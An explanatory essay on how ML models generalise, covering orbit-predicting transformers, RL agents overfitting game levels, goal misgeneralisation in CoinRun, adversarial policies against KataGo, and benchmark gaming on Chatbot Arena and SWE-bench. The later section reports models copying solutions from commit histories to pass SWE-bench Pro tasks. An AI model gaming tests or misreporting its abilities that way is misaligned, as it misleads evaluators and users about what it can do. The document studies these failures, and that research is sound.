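In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and he could predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = G × m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His laws apply to far more than orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a model trained only to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

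They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. On solar systems outside its training data, its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet didn't move.

Vafa and colleagues then looked at how the model learned a new task. When a model has only a few examples, the way it fills the gaps shows what it learned in earlier training. Newtonian mechanics describes a system by its masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up its *state*. If the model had learned to represent orbits this way, it should easily learn any simple function of the state.

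1. They created 100 small datasets. In each, the correct output was a different simple function of the state.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
3. They gave all the copies the same new orbits and checked whether orbits in similar states received similar outputs.

Often they did not. The copies gave different outputs for orbits in very similar states and similar outputs for orbits in very different ones.

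They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force. For our solar system, they gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and described its force predictions using *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of systems produced five different formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple predictor that had access to the true state, so the task was possible.

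Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The formulas alone are weak evidence for this, because a search will also return odd formulas if the predictions are mostly noise. Either way, the model had not learned Newton's law in a form it could apply to a new task.

The same team found a clearer sign of what models learn instead when it studied Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs. The team trained models to predict the next move from earlier moves, and their top prediction was legal more than 99% of the time. When the team fine-tuned one to draw the board, the board it drew was often wrong but had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had learned enough about the board to predict moves, which was all its training rewarded.

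Their figures also show that training can be useful even when a model does poorly on this test. On the Othello version, the transformer did no better than an untrained copy. But when both were fine-tuned to tell which player had more discs, the trained model was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%.

In an additional experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces. The sun was at the origin and the masses were fixed, so force times squared distance was constant, and one known value was enough to calculate the others. Most of the predictions were still poor. The experiment covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three. It tested whether the models would recognise a law that their training text almost certainly contained.

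### Was the training too narrow?

The model may have failed because every sun in the simulated solar systems was much heavier than its planets, so it had little need to learn about mass. To check this, Vafa and colleagues trained another model on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range. They also made the test easier by showing the new model two correct answers from each orbit it had to complete. It still failed, and the search for a formula returned one in which force fell exponentially with distance.

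*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information about which intervals were close together and had to learn this from examples. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, it had learned this only roughly. The best linear formula for recovering a coordinate from the model's representation of its token explained 86% of the variation. A model can't apply a law that depends on distance unless it can calculate distances accurately, so the information it needed was barely available.

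Liu and colleagues trained new models on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the models would learn to handle their own small errors. They used *linear probes*, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches some known quantity. In a model that could use up to 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but explained only about 90% of the variation in force. Probes explained 99.9% of the variation in force when the model could use only two positions, but they recovered the ellipse less well. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

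A little mechanics explains why two positions favour force. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given only two positions has to calculate the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Two positions are enough only because Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' main dataset, the suns' masses varied up to tenfold, and a sun's mass cannot be worked out from two positions. The remedy therefore relied on the researchers knowing which information the law required. The Keplerian model also made better long-range predictions, so a developer choosing by score would have kept it.

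In a blog post about this work, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that the training was too narrow. If a model has only one task, many different internal models of the world may do equally well at it. His first suggestion for getting Newton's laws is to train on more varied tasks, because Newton's laws help predict chaotic motion and ellipses don't. This explains the result well, but it also supports Vafa and colleagues' main claim that accurate prediction doesn't show which rule a model has learned. The experiments in *From Kepler to Newton* changed the input format and the number of visible positions, but did not test whether more varied tasks would have worked.

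Linear probes and similar methods also need controls. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, trained three models on video of a swinging pendulum and searched their internal values for a quantity that stays constant during a swing, as energy does. The quantity found had a correlation of about 0.97 with the pendulum's true energy. But the same search on six untrained models gave correlations of up to 0.91, so a physical quantity can be recoverable from a network that has learned nothing.

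Bao got better evidence by intervening in the predictions. When the models predicted many frames ahead without seeing new ones, the energy-like quantity drifted. Holding it closer to its starting value reduced the error by about 3% in all three models, while holding a random quantity steady usually increased the error a lot. But in one model, three of the 20 random quantities reduced the error more than the energy-like one did. The models seem to have learned something close to conservation of energy without reliably following it.

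Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closer to testing Liu's suggestion. They trained transformers to predict orbits and gave some of them a second task, such as predicting the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant during an orbit. This improved the orbit forecasts, even though the part of the network that predicted angular momentum was not used to make them. An extra task can therefore help even when the original data stay the same. But Christou and colleagues calculated the correct answers for the second task from physics they already knew, and they warn that predicting a physical quantity better does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

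## Agents trained on games

An agent trained on a game produces much of its own training data, unlike an image classifier, which learns from photographs that somebody else has chosen. The agent's moves determine which situations it reaches, so if it always turns left at a fork, it gets no practice with whatever is on the right. Games are useful for studying how this affects generalisation because researchers can change one feature of a game, keep everything else the same and observe what a trained agent does.

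### Why researchers chose games

The score in a game can serve as the reward, so nobody has to grade the agent's actions. Practice is quick and almost unlimited, because a computer can run many copies of a game much faster than people play. In a two-player game, an agent can also learn by *self-play*, which means playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

In 2013, researchers released the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first system to combine reinforcement learning with deep neural networks and solve many of these games appeared in 2015, and that by 2020 agents had reached superhuman scores on all of them. The 2015 system, DQN, used the same network design and learning procedure for every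 game, but its developers trained a separate network for each one, so the procedure was more general than any single trained agent. DeepMind's AlphaGo (2016) and AlphaZero (2018) later reached superhuman strength at Go, and its AlphaStar (2019) reached grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II.

Researchers usually tested an Atari agent on the same game and levels it had trained on. This was a reasonable way to compare learning procedures when learning a game at all was still difficult, and Atari games have no separate levels for testing. But these tests couldn't detect overfitting. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) suggest in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that this is also why researchers seldom used the standard methods for reducing overfitting, which bring no visible benefit when the training and test levels are identical.

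### Memorised levels

To measure the overfitting, Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, the game in which Chollet classed success on new levels as local generalisation. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters. It receives a reward only for collecting a coin at the far right. The team trained some agents on between 100 and 16,000 generated levels and others on a practically endless supply, for 256 million timesteps each (a timestep is one choice of action). It then tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table shows what percentage of levels agents completed with a small network and with a larger one.

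| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent trained on 100 levels could perform almost perfectly on them and still fail a third of new levels. The larger network did better than the small one on new levels only when it had more levels to learn from. In a second game, the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the squares around it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and the difference disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

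Making some of the agent's actions random during training improved its performance on new levels more than any of the standard methods the team took from image classification. A plausible reason is that random actions take the agent off its usual path, so it has to learn what to do from more positions.

A follow-up paper, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), extended the test to 16 generated games, called Procgen. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost all the games, and they needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to perform as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

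The same paper describes an experiment that imitates how researchers had trained Atari agents. Each attempt began at level one of a fixed sequence, moved to the next level after a success and ended at the first failure. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels, and their rising scores looked like progress. When the researchers then presented levels in a random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about levels in general. An agent in a fixed sequence can succeed by learning what to do at each point, much as the student with old exam papers learns answers.

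### A wrong goal, competently pursued

An agent that completes 98% of new CoinRun levels has not memorised them, but it may have learned to run to the end of each level rather than go for the coin. Both earned the same score because the coin was at the far right of every level, in training and in testing. Running to the end would then be a shortcut, like recognising cows by the grass behind them.

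In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on ordinary levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ran past the coin. This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent still acts capably in an unfamiliar situation but earns little reward, as if it were pursuing some other goal.

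The raw score can hide the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference is small and could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Whenever it missed the coin, it continued to the right.

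How can anyone tell a wrong goal from plain incompetence? Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d), summed over possible fixed policies d

One test for goal misgeneralisation compares the probability of an agent's path if the agent is pursuing some goal with its probability if the agent follows a fixed policy with no goal. If the agent earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid, the researchers' method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy was goal-directed when it went reliably to the place where the goal had been during training, and about 7% when it had memorised one route and got stuck after its starting point moved. The calculation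 quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun the researchers judged by watching the agent and running further experiments.

One of those experiments compared the part of the agent that chooses actions with the value function that guides its training. The value function gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the value was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So even "the agent's goal" is a simplification, because the two parts had learned different things, and neither had learned to get the coin.

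Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure. More levels of the original kind could not have prevented it, because the coin would have been at the end of those too. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level could find coins anywhere. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large region before agents stopped relying on location. A developer therefore has to think of the right feature to vary, and can't assume that a little variety will be enough.

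In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow diagonal line. When the agent then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer intended, because nothing in training distinguished "yellow things" from "diagonal lines".

### Positions that self-play misses

Go seems to leave much less room for these problems. The rules and the board stay the same, the goal is to win, and a strong program has played a huge number of different games. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and KataGo uses the network to search ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in *visits* per move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64.

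Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo, with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The program lost to human amateurs but won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It also won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits per move, a search that would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

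The attacker leads KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records. Without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The method also works against other leading Go programs.

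These results conflict with the Elo system's assumption that one number can describe a player's strength. The system gives each player a rating, R, and predicts that player A will score 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)) on average against player B, so a 97% score implies a lead of about 600 points. But KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, and no set of ratings can describe this cycle. A high rating shows that a player does well against the opponents it has met, and in self-play those opponents all resemble the player. In idealised versions of self-play, players provably approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training had not reached one.

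*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) addresses whether more training could close the gap. It examines three defences, with new attackers trained against each. In the table, the defending program always had 65,536 visits per move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games from positions with rings (version of May 2024) | 56% |
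| The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds | 42% |
| The researchers trained a new program with a transformer in place of the convolutional network | 78% |

The first two defences worked against the attackers they were meant for. After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier attackers, but a new one still often won by capturing a slightly different kind of ring. The differences between these rings are subtle to a person and do not make them harder to defend against. A beginner who understands the danger can apply the lesson to all of them, whereas the program seems to have learned about particular shapes.

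The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore certain positions. They have not proved this, and their own defences suggest that it is only part of the explanation, because a program trained on many positions with rings still did not generalise well from them. They suggest, but did not test, training against a more varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's developers did.

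### When Atari games become easier

A drop in score on a changed game might mean only that the new version is harder. Blüml and colleagues avoided this problem by making Atari games easier. Their collection, HackAtari, changes games by overwriting values in the console's memory while the game runs. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and in one variation all the cars stand still.

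One study compared agents with people on 15 games, with one variation of each. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of a game, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The people (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as their number) practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variation for 15. They scored higher on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze. The agents' scores fell on most of the variations. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learned directly from the screen, but it still lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15.

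The comparison is less even than it looks. The researchers picked these variations because most agents did badly on them and they expected people to do better, so the 15 games do not show how often agents fail on easier games in general. On a wider set of variations, IMPALA's average also dropped considerably but stayed above the human expert level. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents could not, and they had prior knowledge, such as what a road is.

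Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents had chosen the right actions for the wrong reasons. The evidence for this is good in Pong, where the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so the paddle's position reveals the ball's height. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that agents relied on the opponent's paddle and played worse when it was hidden or moved differently. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which gave the false impression that the agent was following the ball.

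For other games, a lower score has several possible explanations. The agent may have memorised what to do at each point of a game that always begins in nearly the same way. It may have learned a goal or cue that only happened to fit the original game, as in Pong. Or it may have learned to judge the movement of cars well, but never have practised on a road where nothing moves. These failures need different remedies, and a developer can't tell from the score alone which to try. More levels would help with memorisation, breaking the link between paddle and ball would help with the Pong shortcut, and starting some games from unusual positions might give the agent the practice it lacked.

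Giving agents a list of the objects on the screen, instead of raw pixels, made them insensitive to changes of colour. The performance of one such agent, which used decision trees, fell by only 20% overall on the wider set. But all the object-based agents did much worse on most variations that changed how the game worked.

### From simple games to mathematics

The agents described so far started from random parameters and were trained only on their game. Language models are pretrained before they are trained on a game, and two papers from 2025 report that training them on simple games made them better at mathematics.

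Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models by having them play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. Each model played both sides and received a reward only at the end of a game. The training included no mathematics problems. The researchers then gave the models eight tests, six of them in mathematics. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table shows average scores.

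| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains are large for the three base models, which had not yet been through ordinary post-training, and small for the other two. Games may therefore have mainly taught the base models to set out their reasoning and give an answer in the required form. Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Before training, the smallest base model did worse than random moves at Kuhn poker and noughts and crosses, so it may often have failed to play properly. An instruction-tuned model that had not trained on these games averaged 57.6% against a fixed opponent over six games, close to the 59.5% of the model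 trained by self-play.

Better form is probably not the whole explanation. A model trained against random opponents didn't improve at reasoning, even though it also had to produce moves in the right form. Training against a fixed, competent opponent helped less than self-play. Liu and colleagues argue that the models learned habits such as working through cases one by one. Another language model found this habit in 72% of late game records and 71% of mathematics solutions, but these figures don't show that the games caused its use in mathematics. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest model's score to 43.4, so the other two games added only about a point.

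In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. The training tasks were the arcade game Snake and a puzzle in which the model had to say whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model's average gain on three visual mathematics benchmarks was larger than that of MM-Eureka, which other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and the rotation puzzle helped more with questions about angles and lengths.

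The model's training was not purely about games, because the prompts for Snake included advice on mathematical thinking, such as calculating how many squares away each apple was. Another language model wrote this advice. The researchers report that prompt design was critical to the result. The model may therefore have improved partly because it practised following mathematical advice while playing Snake.

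Xie and colleagues also tested the model on seven Atari games that it had not trained on, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. But Ms. Pac-Man, which awards points by the hundred, accounts for 700 of the 998 extra points. The Pong score did not change, and the Breakout score fell from 9 to 0. A sum of raw points mostly reflects the games that award the most points, so "nearly double" exaggerates how broadly the model improved.

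Both papers are evidence that training on a narrow game can affect performance on very different tasks, at least when the model already has broad pretraining. They do not show that a model can learn mathematics from Snake. A simpler explanation is that the models already had much of the necessary knowledge and the games taught them to use it more reliably, which would also explain why models with more post-training gained less. Both papers used models that were small even by 2025 standards, so they do not establish whether current frontier models would gain anything from such games.

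### Tests with unfamiliar games

Atari games are a weak test of how a language model handles novelty, since its pretraining text very likely discusses how to play them. Modified versions of the games will not stay new either. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to the particular changes in HackAtari, a benchmark of such versions, as it becomes more popular.

A larger and continually renewed set of games would make such preparation harder. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes games made for people as a scalable, open-ended way to evaluate general intelligence in machines, and the test ARC-AGI-3 also uses game-like environments. Ordinary players can provide a standard of comparison for games made for people. But designers reuse ideas, so a game with a new name and new graphics may still consist of jumping over gaps and collecting coins. Developers can also train agents on huge numbers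 of generated worlds, as DeepMind did with XLand, and so cover many of those ideas in advance. A fair comparison would therefore need to record each player's prior practice and give people and machines the same instructions and the same time to learn.

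## What happens to a benchmark when developers optimise for it

A high score on a well-known benchmark attracts attention and funding, so developers have good reason to aim for one. But some ways of raising a score do little for the ability the benchmark is named after. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to AI leaderboards and also quotes Goodhart's more cautious wording, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. For benchmarks, the regularity is that better models get higher scores.

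A model's benchmark score can overstate its ability in four main ways. The training data may include test items, which researchers call *contamination*. Developers may train on items that closely resemble the test. They may build many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Some test items may also be faulty, so that a correct answer fails or an incorrect one passes. All of this can happen without anyone cheating. A company that trains on public code will pick up solutions to a coding benchmark unintentionally, and any sensible engineer keeps the version that tests best.

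### Choosing the version with the best score

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model. Their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and luck in which items are on the test adds an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1 point. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points. If everything follows normal curves, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

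expected lead in score = 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 points

expected lead in true accuracy = 2.64 × 1² / (1² + 1²) = 1.32 points

The developer was right to choose this version, because it is probably better than the others. But half of its lead is luck and will disappear on new items. This selection effect occurs even if the developer is honest. It becomes gaming when the developer knowingly presents the winning score as if it came from a single test, or builds versions to suit the test rather than the task.

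Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, became the best-known case. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which, like the Elo system for Go programs, describes each player's strength with one number. This method assumes the results are an unbiased sample of each player's performance.

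Singh and colleagues, most of whom work at Cohere, which has models on the site, analysed records of about 2 million of these contests. They found that some companies were testing several unreleased versions at once and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and Google had 10 in the first three months of that year. They found none from academic laboratories.

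To see how much private testing could help, the team submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, the site's operator, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but private testing helps because of this noise, since a company can discard the 1,052 and publish the 1,069.

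The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would, by luck, score about 22 points too high on average. More votes reduce the error, and LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. An advantage of 10 to 20 points could move a model past several close rivals, but it couldn't take a weak model to the top.

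Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their results are hard to use. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena points out that the simulated gain also depends on how much variation the researchers assumed between versions.

The two sides disagree more deeply about what a larger gain would mean. The Cohere team submitted two different versions of another model, both serious candidates for release, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models in between. LMArena argues that any substantial gain of this kind comes from having a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. As in the example of the 20 versions, some of the gain is probably real, but it is a gain in how much Arena visitors prefer the model's answers to the prompts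 they happen to type.

LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says its policy on testing unreleased models has been public since March 2024 and that anyone can submit private versions if it has the capacity to test them. It did promise that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. New votes are in effect a new test set, so this is a good way to correct scores that were high by luck.

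### Training on questions like those in the test

New votes don't help if a developer has trained a model for the kind of question that voters ask. Arena prompts change from month to month, but many recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A company with many models on the site sees more of these prompts and can prepare for later ones.

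The team tested how much such preparation helps by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with a different share of Arena data each time. They then evaluated the resulting models on ArenaHard, in which a language model judges answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts, and on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
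|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign that the benefit was specific to Arena prompts. But MMLU is a weak check because it mostly tests knowledge, which a short period of training on conversations would be unlikely to add much to. Tests of writing or instruction-following would have shown more clearly how far the improvement extended.

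LMArena objected that the result is not evidence about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard involves no human voters. The Cohere team had relied on a reported correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings. The objection is fair, because a correlation across existing models is the kind of regularity Goodhart had in mind, and it may not hold for a model trained to do well on one of the two tests.

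Training on similar questions, much as Sutskever's first student did for contests, is not always a fault. If the Arena's visitors are typical of a company's customers, a model trained on their questions will serve those customers better. Such training becomes a problem when somebody treats the score as evidence of general ability. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a blog post named after a *Nature* headline, lists reliance on similar training items separately from contamination. Searching the training data for test items will not detect this reliance.

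### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

Contamination and faulty items can reinforce each other, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, which was for a time the standard test of whether AI models can do software engineering. OpenAI released it in 2024, after experts had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. The problems come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model receives a report of a bug or a missing feature, along with the code as it was before anyone dealt with the report, and has to change the code. The model doesn't see the tests that decide whether its change passes.

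By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

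The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that required details a correct solution didn't need. In one case, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", but the problem description doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the model was never asked to do. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

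If nobody could solve those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole rise of the previous six months. In one task, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the report did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, so these figures don't prove that the six-month rise came from memory.

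OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to see what they had memorised. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

A model that reproduces an answer may have been able to work it out without remembering it, as with the training item that asks for 2¹⁰⁰. Faulty test items give better evidence of memorisation than sound ones, because a strong programmer can fix an ordinary bug without having seen the solution but is unlikely to guess the arbitrary name that a hidden test requires. A model that passes many of these faulty tests has probably seen the solutions.

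The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The other 362 problems may have fewer tests that are too strict, but they may also have tests that are too lax, which an audit of failures would tend to miss. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

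The best pass rate on the replacement's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 suspect tasks. AI agents reviewed these tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review, software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

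Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict, and some leave out requirements or mislead the model. Others have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes, so the faults can raise or lower scores. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed about 587 of the 731 tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The AI review attributed only about 30 broken tasks to incomplete tests, so at least 26 of the passes must have come on tasks with faults that should have made them harder.

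The model may have guessed some hidden requirements from the surrounding code. It may also have copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Those models were gaming the test, whether or not their developers wanted them to.

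### What happens when researchers rebuild a test

The most direct way to measure overfitting to a test is to make a new test by the same method and run existing models on it. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) did this for two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet test.

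The paper concludes that repeated use of the old test was an unlikely cause of the drop, and that the new images were probably slightly harder. If years of work on the same test images had inflated scores, the newest models' scores should have dropped most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each extra point on the old test would then have come with less than a point on the new one. Instead, it came with more than a point, and the models stayed in almost exactly the same order.

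The best defence of benchmarks is that they can identify the better models even when their scores are too high. ImageNet scores overstated models' accuracy on new photographs by more than ten points, even when the photographs were collected in nearly the same way as the originals. But someone who used those scores to choose the best model would still have chosen well. Hardt's ImageNot experiment supports the same conclusion for models trained from scratch on different data.

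The size of the test set helps explain why the rankings survived, because picking the best of many models is much less likely to produce a false winner on a large test than on a small one. Suppose many equally good models each get 75% right on average. On 10,000 test images, the standard error of one score is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 10,000), or 0.43 of a percentage point. The best of 1,000 such models would score about 3.24 standard errors above average by chance, a lead of 1.4 points. On a test of 500 items, with average accuracy at 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the best of just 20 models would lead by 3.3 points. These figures assume that the models' errors are independent. Real models tend to fail on the same items, which makes the lead from luck smaller.

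Making a benchmark larger does not protect it against contamination. The image models in the 2019 experiment learned from a fixed set of training images, whereas a language model may have read the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether rankings of today's language models are sound. A common precaution is to keep some questions secret. Scale Labs says it has a private set of questions for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of academic knowledge, and periodically uses it to check for overfitting to the public questions. If the two sets are equally hard and a model does much better on the public one, its public score is too high.

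### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions are secret and its answer key has no errors. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE to a museum in the children's book from which their paper takes its title. Grover, a character from *Sesame Street*, visits the museum, which claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. One room is for carrots and another is for things that can tickle you. The last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that a proper test of general vision or general language understanding would use tasks chosen systematically or with the help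 of a theory of those abilities. The tasks in these benchmarks were mostly ones for which data were easy to get.

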